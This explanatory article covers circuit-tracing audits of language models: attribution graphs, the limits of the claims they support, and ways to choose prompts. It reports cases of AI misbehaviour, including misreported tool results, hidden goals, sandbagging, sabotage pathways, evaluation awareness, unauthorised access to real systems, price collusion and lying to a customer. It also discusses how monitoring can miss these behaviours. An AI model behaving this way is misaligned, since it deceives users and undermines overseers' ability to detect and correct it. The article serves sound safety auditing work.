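# Choosing which behaviours and prompts a circuit-based audit should examine

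## What a circuit-based audit traces and what it can claim

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Most testers give the model a prompt and read the reply. In a circuit-based audit, the auditor also traces the internal steps that led to a chosen output and checks whether any of them is cause for concern, such as a goal that does not appear in the reply or reasoning that works backwards from the answer the user hoped for. A circuit is a group of internal components together with their effects on one another. The term comes from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to describe a neural network's computations in terms people can understand.

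Interest in circuit-based evidence has grown as observing models from the outside has become less dependable. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. People who monitor a model by reading its written reasoning may therefore miss more. But an auditor can trace only one prompt at a time, and a widely used model receives far more prompts than anyone could trace. The choice of which prompts to examine determines much of what the auditor can claim about the model.

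### From a prompt to an attribution graph

The auditor's main tool is the attribution graph, a diagram of the internal steps by which a model produced one output token on one prompt. Anthropic researchers described the method in two companion papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build the graphs, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model.

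An introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". A person would get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The model might do the same, or it might just have learned the pairing of Dallas with Austin from its training text. The output is the same in both cases, so an auditor can't tell from the output alone which one happened.

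Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer. Its attention layers move information between token positions, and its multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which are banks of artificial neurons, process the information at each position. These neurons are a poor starting point for an audit because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate the MLPs using features, which are sparsely active units that often stand for a concept a person can name. Replacing the MLPs with this network produces the replacement model, a more interpretable approximation of the original.

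The imitating network is a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the model's internal state *x* at one layer and becomes active only when a weighted sum of that state passes a threshold. An active feature adds to the imitated MLP output at its own layer and at every later one, so the imitated output at layer *ℓ* is the sum of contributions from all active features at layers up to *ℓ*. Training reduces both the squared difference between the imitated and true MLP outputs and a penalty on activity, which keeps most features inactive most of the time. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which 235 on average were active at any given token. After training, an analyst reads passages on which a feature is active and gives it a label such as "Texas".

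Circuits can also be traced through ordinary MLP neurons instead of learned features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that these neurons give as sparse a description as the features of sparse autoencoders, an older relative of the transcoder, and they built a method that traces neurons directly. An auditor using this method might not need to train a replacement model, but would still have as many prompts to examine.

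The imitation is also imperfect. For Haiku, the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. For a smaller 18-layer research model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on only half of a test set from which the team had filtered out the easiest tokens. For each prompt, the researchers compute what the features failed to reproduce and add it back as error nodes, so that the corrected version gives the same output as the original model, but only on that prompt. An error node feeds into later nodes, but nobody can interpret it, and the graph contains nothing that feeds into it, so a path can't be traced back past it.

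The researchers treat attention more crudely. They record how strongly each position attended to every other position on the prompt, then hold these attention patterns fixed, along with the factors that rescale the model's internal state. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes the same freezing in a recent application. Freezing these values makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear, so it can be calculated by multiplying and adding. However, it also means an analyst can see that information about Dallas reached the end of the prompt but not why the model moved it there.

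With everything else frozen, each edge of the graph has an exact value:

*A*(*s*→*t*) = *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s*→*t*)

Here *a*(*s*) is the activity of the source feature and *w*(*s*→*t*) is the combined weight of all the direct routes from the source to the target. The edges coming into a feature add up to the total input it receives before its threshold applies. We can therefore calculate how much of the "Texas" activity came from "Dallas", at least within the corrected replacement model.

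A full graph has too many edges to read, often millions even for short prompts. Ameisen and colleagues prune it by estimating how much each node influences the output along all paths. If *A* is now the matrix of absolute edge strengths, scaled so that the inputs to each node sum to one, the total influence is *A* + *A*² + *A*³ and so on, which equals (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*, where *I* is the identity matrix. They then remove nodes and edges with little influence on the output. The default setting removes about nine nodes in ten and reduces the behaviour explained by roughly a fifth. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain.

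In the last reduction, an analyst manually groups related features into supernodes, each of which is read as one step in the graph. For example, one of the Texas features in the Dallas graph responds to text about law and government in Texas, but that distinction is irrelevant to this prompt, so the analyst groups it with the others under "Texas". Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features automatically and found no method that covered the groupings they needed. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, a 2026 extension of the technique to models that also process images, still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit.

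In the small diagram that results for Dallas, "Dallas" promotes "Texas", "capital" promotes "say a capital", and both paths lead to "say Austin" and the output. "Dallas" also connects directly to "Austin". So the answer to the opening question is that the model uses both genuine two-step reasoning and a shortcut.

The diagram is still a hypothesis at this point, because it describes the replacement model. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues inhibited one supernode at a time in the original model, forcing its features to a negative multiple of their normal activity. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model continued with words that were not capitals. They also took the features for California from a matching prompt about Oakland, activated them in the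 Dallas prompt and suppressed those for Texas. The model then answered "Sacramento". This swap is the most persuasive result because it produced the specific wrong answer the diagram had predicted, whereas simply damaging the model could have produced any number of wrong answers.

In an August 2025 review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind also reported the same "Texas" step, and the same shortcuts, in the small open model Gemma-2-2B. Graphs generally match the model less closely than this example suggests. Across pairs of features, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence computed from the graph and the effect of switching off the earlier feature in the original model. The discrepancies grew with the number of layers between an intervention and its effect.

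### Behaviour, prompt and token

The Dallas diagram explains what caused one output token, called the target token, on one prompt. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call such graphs "execution traces", as opposed to general algorithms. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general.

An auditor chooses a behaviour, a prompt and a target token before tracing anything. In Lindsey and colleagues' study of rhyme, the behaviour was writing rhyming verse, the prompt asked for a couplet about a man who grabs a carrot, and the target token was "rabbit", the last word of the second line. Tracing back from that word, the researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The model had candidate endings in place and wrote towards one of them. If the researchers had traced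 only a word in the first line, their graph could not have included the features at the line break, because a token's causes come before it.

In a safety audit, the behaviour might be misreporting of failed work, the prompt a transcript in which an AI agent declares a broken program finished, and the token the word at which its report departs from the facts. The auditor may make a separate mistake at each level, by picking a behaviour that the model does not have, a prompt on which the behaviour does not occur, or a token that the relevant mechanism did not influence. There are also many tokens to choose from, since a reply of 400 tokens offers 400 possible graphs and an agent's transcript can be much longer. In 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues still considered it an open question whether the method scales to contexts of thousands of tokens.

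### How many graphs can be read, and how fast

Lindsey and colleagues wrote that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is the best-known figure for the method's yield, but it is informal, and the team called the yield difficult to quantify precisely. The figure covers only one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and one tool, the 30-million-feature transcoder. The people who built the tool also judged which insights were satisfying, and the prompts were not a random sample.

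An audit needs a stricter standard than satisfaction, so from here on a graph counts as readable only if an analyst can use it to state a mechanism definite enough to test by intervention. A quarter is a reasonable first guess at the share of graphs that will be readable in a new audit, but not a reliable one. The share will probably differ for long agent transcripts, another model or a different transcoder, and auditors will have to measure it. Prompts whose graphs are unreadable may also differ from the rest in ways that matter for safety, so auditors can't simply drop them from the count.

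Reading a graph takes longer than generating one. Anthropic released software for generating graphs on open models in May 2025 (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025), with a public interface on Neuronpedia, where people had generated more than 7,000 graphs by August. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained analyst can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and that the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours. Interventions take additional time. These times apply when the method works. If an analyst spends an hour on every unreadable graph before abandoning it, and a quarter of the graphs are readable, each readable one takes four or five hours. At that rate, one person would need ten to twelve weeks to get through a hundred readable graphs, not including any tests.

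The published cases are also a selection. Lindsey and colleagues describe their examples as success cases and as "undoubtedly a biased sample", shaped by what their tools can detect. A reader who goes through them will overestimate how legible the model is and won't learn how common any of the mechanisms are.

### Four kinds of claim

Auditors and readers can draw four quite different kinds of statement from a set of graphs, and much confusion comes from using evidence for one kind to support another.

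A mechanism claim is the most modest kind. It is the claim that, on a particular prompt, the model reached a particular token at least partly through a particular mechanism. It requires a readable graph and an intervention in the original model that has the predicted effect. How the auditor found the prompt doesn't matter. Lindsey and colleagues call such findings "existence proofs", and even one can be very important in a safety audit because it refutes the claim that a model never does such a thing.

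The words "at least partly" are needed because an answer can have more than one cause. One model that Lindsey and colleagues examined had been trained to pursue a hidden goal of satisfying the known biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One such bias favoured chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". In the graph, features representing the reward-model biases pushed weakly towards that answer, while ordinary recipe features pushed more strongly, through what looks like a hardwired habit. Yet when the researchers suppressed the bias features, the answer changed to "vegetables". It would be defensible to report that the hidden goal caused the answer, but misleading to leave out the other route.

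A threat claim is a claim that the auditor looked for a named danger and did not find it. The auditor needs a description of the danger precise enough to recognise its mechanism in a graph, and prompts on which that mechanism would be active if the model had it. Such prompts are hard to secure, partly because a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. The auditor also needs an estimate of sensitivity, the probability that the audit detects a mechanism that is present and active on the prompts traced. One way to estimate this is to plant a known mechanism in a test model and see whether auditors who have not been told about it can find it. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues proposed a benchmark of such tests, called auditing games.

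How much an empty search should lower an auditor's estimate of danger depends on the method's sensitivity. Let *p* be the starting probability that a dangerous mechanism exists and is active on the chosen prompts, and *s* the sensitivity. If false alarms never occur, the probability after an empty search is *p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*). An auditor who starts at 20% would end at about 2% with a sensitivity of 90%, but at about 16% with a sensitivity of 25%. Lindsey and colleagues judged that failing to find problems with their own method would justify only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous, since there was a significant chance of having missed them.

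In a rate claim, the auditor states that the mechanism is active on less than a given share of the prompts in a population. To make this claim, the auditor has to define the population, have a sampling frame for it (the list from which the sample is drawn) and select prompts from that list at random. Hand-picked prompts cannot support a rate claim, however many there are. Even if an auditor traces 100 randomly drawn prompts with a perfect detector and finds no activity, a true rate of almost 3% is still compatible with the result at the usual 95% confidence. On a service that handles a million prompts a day, that would be nearly 30,000 occurrences a day.

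The final claim, clearance, is that the model contains no unknown dangerous mechanism. The public and many policymakers would most like to hear this claim. Supporting it would require a complete description of the model's computation that holds for every input and is clear enough for someone to recognise a danger nobody had described beforehand. Combining graphs of individual prompts does not produce such a description. The more direct route is to read the network's weights as one reads a computer program, without reference to any prompt, but Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still call this "an ambitious hope" in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They studied one obstacle to it in a single-layer transformer, where some strong connections between components look meaningful but are useless or harmful to the model's behaviour.

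Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could make progress on directly, and Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic towards present-day safety work. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire is more optimistic. Quoted in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, he estimated from preliminary audits that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job (a pole is one direction, positive or negative, of a neuron's activity). He also argued that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding selected parts. If he is right, the prospects for clearance are better than they looked in 2025. But by the same estimate about 2–4% of the poles are not yet understood, and understanding each part is not enough to know everything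 the parts can do together.

The mechanism claim covers only what the auditor traced. The rate and clearance claims explicitly go beyond that, and the threat claim does too once someone takes "not found" to mean "not there". Any claim about prompts, behaviours or mechanisms that weren't traced is a coverage claim, and its validity depends on which behaviours and prompts the auditor selected.

### Three ways to select

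Developers who test models from the outside face the same difficulty. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, starts by acknowledging that nobody can put a model in every possible environment. The company combines fixed tests for known failures, observation of real use, and AI agents that search for failures no existing test covers, and it uses each to answer a different question. Strategies for choosing what to trace fall into similar groups, although a circuit-based audit searches for a mechanism as well as a bad output.

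In threat-led selection, the auditor starts from a threat model or a known incident and assembles a threat-led prompt set by writing or picking prompts that should reveal a specific danger. In random sampling, the auditor draws prompts at random from a record of the model's use, usually its deployment traffic. In an open search, the auditor runs an unsupervised search for unusual mechanisms, without specifying in advance what to look for, and uses the results to choose which prompts to examine more closely.

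## Choosing behaviours and prompts from threat models and known incidents

An auditor who starts from a threat model has to turn a plain-language concern, such as "the model might hide its failures from us", into a prompt and a target token. This means deciding which behaviour would reveal the threat, which internal mechanism would count as evidence of it, which prompts should activate that mechanism, and which nearly identical prompts should not. It is best to make these decisions before looking at a graph, because graphs contain hundreds of features, many with suggestive labels, and an auditor who decides afterwards what counts as alarming will usually find something alarming.

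An auditor who starts from a known incident already has a behaviour and a prompt to examine. They then trace circuits to find the cause, and can use the explanation to write new prompts.

### From a threat to a set of prompts

AI agents do much of their work through tools, such as a program that runs code, and the person supervising an agent often reads only its summary of what the tools returned. One threat is that a model conceals failed tool calls, so that people rely on broken work. The behaviour chosen to examine this threat should be something an auditor can check without guessing at motives. In this case, it is a reply that claims the tool returned a value different from the one in the tool's log. If the logged value is 492, a model that writes "the tool returned 492, but the answer should be 491" has not misreported the result.

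These numbers come from a real case in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), which describes the model's testing. A tool returned 492 for a maths problem whose correct answer is 491, and the model told the user that the tool had returned 491.

At least three mechanisms could produce such a reply, and the auditor should write down what each would look like in a graph. If the model is concealing the failure, features for misleading the user, or for the result the user wants, should be active before the number appears and make it more likely. If the model worked out the answer while reading the problem, features for that earlier answer should contribute more to the number than features for the tool's output. If the model barely uses the tool's output, the paths from it should be weak, and some general expectation about the answer should influence the number instead.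 Only concealment is evidence for the threat, though a supervisor would want to fix all three.

Trigger prompts recreate the situation in which the threat would matter. For this behaviour, the auditor writes tasks in which a tool returns a wrong value, an error message or nothing. The tasks vary in subject, tool and pressure on the model, for example by having the user mention a deadline. Running a prompt many times takes little effort compared with tracing it, so the auditor can first find out which prompts produce misreports and make most of the graphs for those. The auditor should also make a few graphs for prompts on which the model reported honestly, because a mechanism can be active even when another overrides its effect.

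A matched control is a copy of a trigger prompt with one thing changed, so that the suspected mechanism should be inactive or should lead to a different output. The simplest control here has the tool return the correct number. Other changes help to separate the explanations:

| Change to the trigger prompt | If the model is concealing the failure | If an earlier answer outweighs the tool |
|---|---|---|
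| The tool returns the correct number | Concealment features become inactive | Both paths push towards the same number |
| The problem is too hard to solve without the tool | Misreporting continues, with some plausible number | Misreporting stops |
| The user hopes for a different number | The reported number moves towards it | The reported number stays the same |
| The user asks for the right answer, not the tool's output | Concealment features become inactive | The graph hardly changes |

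Controls also protect against misleading labels. A feature labelled "deception" may be active only because the prompt discusses deception. If it is just as active on the control as on the trigger, it can't explain why the model misreported only on the trigger. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 refused to help disguise test prompts so that another model would not recognise them as tests. Anthropic found features for deceptive and harmful behaviour active on the user's request, before the model began its reply, and interpreted them as the model's view of the request rather than its own intent.

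The auditor can also use the written predictions to choose which interventions to try. Suppressing the features for the earlier answer should make the model report 492 if that answer was the cause. Suppressing the concealment features should change the report only if the model was concealing something.

Pairs of prompts take a lot of work, though. If a quarter of graphs are readable, and readability is independent within a pair, both graphs will be readable in only one pair out of 16. The real share is probably higher because matched prompts resemble each other. An auditor can save time by tracing the trigger first and then checking whether the same features are active on the control, which doesn't require a full graph.

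### A grid of threats and contexts

Working through one behaviour this way covers very little of what people fear from a model. An auditor can see how little by drawing a grid with threats as rows, contexts of use as columns and the number of prompts traced in each cell.

Published risk assessments are a convenient source of rows. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes eight pathways by which a model could sabotage an organisation that uses it, with catastrophic results. For each, the company estimates how often the model would have to misbehave and how complex its hardest actions would be. The table combines these pathways with four contexts and shows invented figures for an audit that traced 60 prompts. A dash marks a combination that makes little sense.

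| Pathway | Frequency, complexity | Coding with a person | Unattended agent | Writing training data | Analysis and advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging on safety research | High, low | 12 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Low, high | 10 | 6 | – | 0 |
| Code backdoors for future models | Low, high | 14 | 0 | – | – |
| Poisoning future models' training data | Moderate, moderate | – | 0 | 4 | – |
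| Escaping with its own weights | Low, high | 2 | 8 | – | – |
| Persistent rogue deployment inside the company | Moderate, high | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Sabotage of research at other AI developers | Varied | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sabotage of decisions in major governments | High, moderate | – | 0 | – | 0 |

The auditor's 60 traced prompts leave 12 of the 20 meaningful cells empty. None of the prompts covers rogue deployments or government decisions, and 42 are in the coding column, perhaps because coding prompts are the easiest to write. The column for analysis and advice is also empty, which is a serious gap because Anthropic expects its monitoring of targeted sabotage to be less effective when a model suggests hypotheses or interprets results.

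The estimates of frequency and complexity help an auditor decide what to put in a cell. To do serious damage through diffuse sandbagging (deliberately performing worse than it can), a model would have to do poor work on a great many research tasks, so ordinary research prompts should produce examples. These are hard to tell from honest mistakes, but a graph might help where the output alone can't. A damaging code backdoor, by contrast, might appear in only a handful of sessions, so the auditor has to write prompts that give the model an opportunity to insert one.

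Tracing also adds more in some cells than in others. Much of Anthropic's case rests on reading what its models write as they reason. The company acknowledges that this approach is weaker when the context makes both the incentive to sandbag and the best way to do it obvious, because a model might then sandbag without writing anything that monitors could detect. These prompts are good candidates for tracing.

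The rows include only what their authors thought of. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) keeps the eight pathways, slightly reworded, and one of the eight claims in its argument is that this threat modelling is sufficient. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument for the evaluation organisation METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they worked solely from the company's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. An outside auditor who borrows these rows should add others, such as rows based on incidents at other companies.

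### Tracing the cause of an incident

Anthropic found the misreported tool result through an automated behavioural audit, not from a list of threats. In such an audit, one AI model tests another in many scenarios and scores the transcripts. The researchers first saw that features related to bugs and deception were active inside the model. This was worrying, so they computed an attribution graph to find out whether the model was trying to deceive the user.

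The graph suggested a more benign explanation. Attention to the tool's output promoted the wrong answer through an "ends in 92" feature. But the model had already computed the answer while reading the problem, and an "ends in 91" feature from that point had more influence. This matches the right-hand column of the table of controls.

The deception features became active only after the model had written "491", so they could not have caused it. The researchers also used an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. It described the state just after the number as that of a model about to complete a deceptive response. When the researchers had the model write the user's next message, it wrote one doubting that the output was really 491. Anthropic concluded that the false report came from the earlier computation and that the model then recognised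 it as misleading.

The graph added to the list of active features by showing that the alarming ones came too late to affect the number. But Anthropic describes only one episode and no intervention to confirm the graph, so by the standard of the Dallas example the mechanism is still a hypothesis. The graph also explains only the number, not why the model presented 491 as the tool's output instead of as its own answer. An auditor might have to trace an earlier word to explain that.

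Anthropic also traced a behaviour it calls "answer thrashing", found in a review of training data. In one transcript, the model repeatedly worked out that the area of a triangle was 24 but kept writing 48, remarked that a demon had possessed it, and finally answered 48. The problem had the wrong label in training, so the model had received higher reward for 48. The researchers traced the answer to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the problem, which supported the view that the model had memorised the wrong answer. The graph thus supported an explanation already suggested by the faulty label, unlike in the tool case, where it overturned the first suspicion.

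For other odd behaviours, the researchers used tools that take less effort than a graph. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian or Arabic. Applying an activation oracle to five such transcripts showed that the model had represented the user's supposed language long before it switched. The researchers also used features and oracles to study refusals to help with safety research. This approach seems sensible. A graph is most worth the effort when several mechanisms would explain the same output and some are much more worrying than others.

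Incidents can also provide their own controls. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. An auditor tracing circuits could naturally compare these with the other 34 runs. The matches are only rough because runs diverge as the model acts, so it is best to compare them before the first unsanctioned step.

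An explanation built from one incident will fit that incident, so it needs to be tested on whether it predicts what happens on new trigger prompts and controls.

A more basic limitation of incident-led selection is that it misses mechanisms that leave the output looking ordinary. In all of these cases, people or monitoring models noticed something odd in what the model wrote or did. Open-ended work has a similar limit. Interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks investigating Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic judged that they would probably have caught misaligned goals that were active in a broad variety of contexts, but did not think they were likely to catch misalignment that was inactive in the contexts they studied.

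### Finding prompts that trigger the behaviour

An auditor may have the right threat in mind and still fail to write a prompt that brings out the behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how much different tools help to find hidden behaviours. They trained copies of the open model Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and not to confess to it. They instilled each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it. For each of these, they used two methods of training against confession, which made 56 models. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses at its behaviour. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools.

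With ordinary chat alone, the investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Three of the other tools had the model continue raw text, write the user's next message, or finish a reply whose opening words the investigator had chosen. These did not help on their own, but when an auxiliary model wrote and ran a diverse batch of prompts for each technique, success rose to between 51.6% and 58.0%, the best results in the study. The variety of prompts seems to have mattered more than the technique.

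Such a tool can reveal what triggers a behaviour. For example, some of the models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely discovered this through chat, because it had no reason to pose as an Anthropic researcher. But when the models wrote user messages, the users in them claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator followed this up and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with the weaker training against confession.

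White-box tools, which read or alter a model's internal activity, did less well. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made little difference on the corresponding models trained on conversations, and on models with the stronger training they did worse on average than chat alone. Attribution graphs were not among the tools, so these results don't show how well circuit tracing would do. The results may also be due more to the prompts than to white-box methods, because three of the tools read the model's activity on 50 generic prompts, and a behaviour tied to a particular context may well be inactive on those.

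Earlier results from Anthropic were more favourable to internal tools. In 2025, the company built an AI investigator with chat, interpretability tools and a search tool for training data, and tested it on the model with the hidden goal of pleasing flawed reward models. A single investigator found the goal in 13% of runs. Investigators tended to fixate on their early hypotheses, so the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. The interpretability tools and the data search were key to these successes. The choice of target may partly explain the difference from AuditBench. This model had also learned from synthetic documents, and Sheshadri and colleagues found internal tools most useful on models trained that way. The improvement from pooling is a reason to have several human auditors write trigger prompts separately before they compare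 ideas.

Anthropic built two other agents that correspond to parts of the procedure above. One takes a description of a behaviour and builds a test for it, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. It failed mostly on a few subtle or rare behaviours. The other agent holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel without a named target behaviour. It found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models, although a person had to review its many suspicious transcripts. One of the three it missed, a passive form of research sandbagging, has the same problem as the top row of the grid, because it is easy to confuse with ordinary incompetence, as Anthropic later noted.

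These success rates all come from implanted behaviours, which may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that such narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model. Their hardest models may be a better guide to concealed behaviour. On those models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The investigators were also weaker than today's best models.

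### Evaluation awareness

A well-chosen prompt may still fail to elicit the behaviour being audited if the model recognises it as a test. A model with hidden goals has a reason to behave well whenever it suspects it is being tested, and even a model without them may then be more careful. In its February risk report, Anthropic called evaluation awareness the biggest challenge for its alignment assessments.

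Prompts that auditors write are especially prone to the problem. They tend to be short, lack the clutter of real work, and put a temptation right next to the means of acting on it. A model may also have read about a published scenario. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 a prompt in the format of a well-known experiment from December 2024. Even when the reply contained nothing from that experiment, an activation oracle detected references to the experiment's fictional company and release month.

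The prompts in the worked example may make the model suspect that it is being tested. During training, Anthropic monitored features related to awareness of being tested and found one class of them active, for genuine reasons, in about one in 1,000 transcripts. Some of these transcripts involved tasks that seemed broken, such as querying an empty database or proving a false theorem. A tool that returns an obviously wrong answer may well look like another broken task.

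A model's output is a poor guide to what the model has recognised. When the UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5. But when the testers asked it directly about a single interaction, it correctly recognised the interaction as an evaluation 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. By contrast, Apollo Research, another outside tester, saw early versions of Opus 4.6 talk so openly about being tested that it declined to give a formal assessment, because it did not think the results would reveal much about the model's alignment.

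Anthropic also measured how awareness of being tested affected behaviour. Its researchers computed the difference between the model's internal activity on prompts about being tested and on prompts about having a conversation, then suppressed this pattern during the automated audit. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mainly through cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions. It stayed close to zero on three tests for blackmail, framing people for crimes and research sabotage. The increase might mean that the model behaves worse when it doesn't suspect a test. But considering whether it is being tested may also be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case suppressing that thought would weaken its judgement in real use too.

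Circuit tracing can partly check whether the model recognises a prompt as a test. If features that represent being tested are among the causes of the target token, the auditor knows that the prompt is compromised and can suppress those features to see whether the output changes. If no such features appear in the graph, the model may still be aware of the test, because that awareness may be in the error nodes or may have affected an earlier token. Suppressing the features can also leave some awareness in place. In the blackmail test, suppression nearly eliminated written mentions of being tested, but an activation oracle still found signs of awareness in a fairly high share of transcripts.

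The other remedy is to make prompts more realistic. In its automated audit, Anthropic used the real instructions and tools of its coding product, based some scenarios on high-stakes work inside the company, and added a filter that rejected unrealistic messages. It also reran 9,000 randomly chosen requests from past internal coding sessions and found no sabotage. Prompts from real use contain fewer cues that reveal a test, and researchers can measure how often a model still suspects it is being tested.

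### What a clean result supports

Suppose an auditor traces 40 prompts on which a tool has failed, gets ten readable graphs and finds no sign of concealment in any of them. The auditor can say that, on those ten prompts, the kind of concealment described beforehand made no visible contribution to the reported value. The strength of this evidence against concealment in general depends on the audit's sensitivity and on whether the model recognised the tests. The result doesn't show how often concealment happens in deployment, and it doesn't cover the other rows of the grid.

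The UK AI Security Institute's report on Claude Opus 4.6 is a good example of the wording to use. The institute found no research sabotage on its tasks in three working days of testing. It noted that the model might still sabotage research extremely rarely, only when confident of not being caught, or in response to some other trigger. It also stated that it had tested a limited number of scenarios and no other route to harm.

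Auditors who choose behaviours from threat models risk finding only what they have imagined, and there is good evidence for this. Andon Labs, a testing company, put Claude Opus 4.6 in charge of a simulated vending-machine business to measure its capabilities. The model colluded on prices and lied to a customer about a refund, and Anthropic acknowledged that it would not have anticipated some of this behaviour from its core alignment assessment. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues gave their investigator summaries of conversations based on 106 ready-made scenarios, largely about high-stakes sabotage. The investigator's overall success rate was 30.9% with the summaries, down from 35.5% without them. In runs where it read the summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often, and in half of those runs it used its questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation,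 which investigators without them almost never raised.

Auditors who used a random sample instead of imagined threats would still probably miss rare and severe behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The company searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training, and found no other case as severe. If each incident corresponds to one transcript, a random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had about a one in 120,000 chance of including any of the four. An auditor would have had to draw about 77 million to have an even chance.

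Anthropic found these cases because it knew what to look for. It scanned for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The search also depended on including all the relevant transcripts. An earlier scan covered roughly 141,000 transcripts in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three of the incidents but missed the fourth because nobody had included the set of transcripts that contained it.

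## Sampling prompts from deployment traffic

To estimate how often a mechanism is active in ordinary use, an auditor has to sample prompts at random from deployment traffic. Most of these prompts will be mundane, so a sample small enough to trace is better for measuring common behaviour than for finding rare dangers.

The auditor must decide which population the claim covers, which list to draw from (the sampling frame), what counts as one item, and how to draw the items. Each decision changes what the final percentage means.

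### Population, frame, unit and draw

The definition of a population needs to specify at least a model version, a product and a period. For example, "replies by this model in the consumer chat app during the first two weeks of March" is usable, but "the model's behaviour in deployment" is too vague for anyone to tell whether a given reply belongs to it.

The sampling frame is usually the company's log of conversations, excluding any that the company may not or cannot process. These exclusions can be large. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT conversations to forecast how new OpenAI models would behave after release. They included only users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models, and left out temporary chats, employees' conversations, enterprise customers, the coding product Codex and all traffic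 through the API, which other companies' software uses to call the model. For technical reasons, they also left out conversations with file attachments. They say their estimates best represent this filtered traffic.

An auditor who traces circuits may have to narrow the sampling frame further. It is unclear how well attribution graphs work on contexts of thousands of tokens, so the auditor may want to exclude long conversations. Excluding them is acceptable if the audit's claim then covers only short conversations.

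The sampling unit can be a conversation, a turn (one user message and the reply to it) or a token. Williams and colleagues drew user turns uniformly, which gives a 20-turn conversation 20 times the chance of a one-turn conversation. This suits claims about replies but not claims about conversations. A mechanism that is active on 0.1% of turns, independently each time, will appear in about 2% of 20-turn conversations, so a reader who doesn't know the unit could be wrong about its frequency by a factor of about 20.

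It is better for an audit to sample turns than individual tokens, even though each graph explains only one token. Suppose a mechanism influences four tokens in a 400-token reply, and does so in 1% of replies. It then influences one token in 10,000, so an auditor who traces 300 random tokens has only a 3% chance of hitting it. An auditor who samples turns should apply the same rule for choosing target tokens to every turn. The audit's claim then covers mechanisms that are active at the tokens the rule selects.

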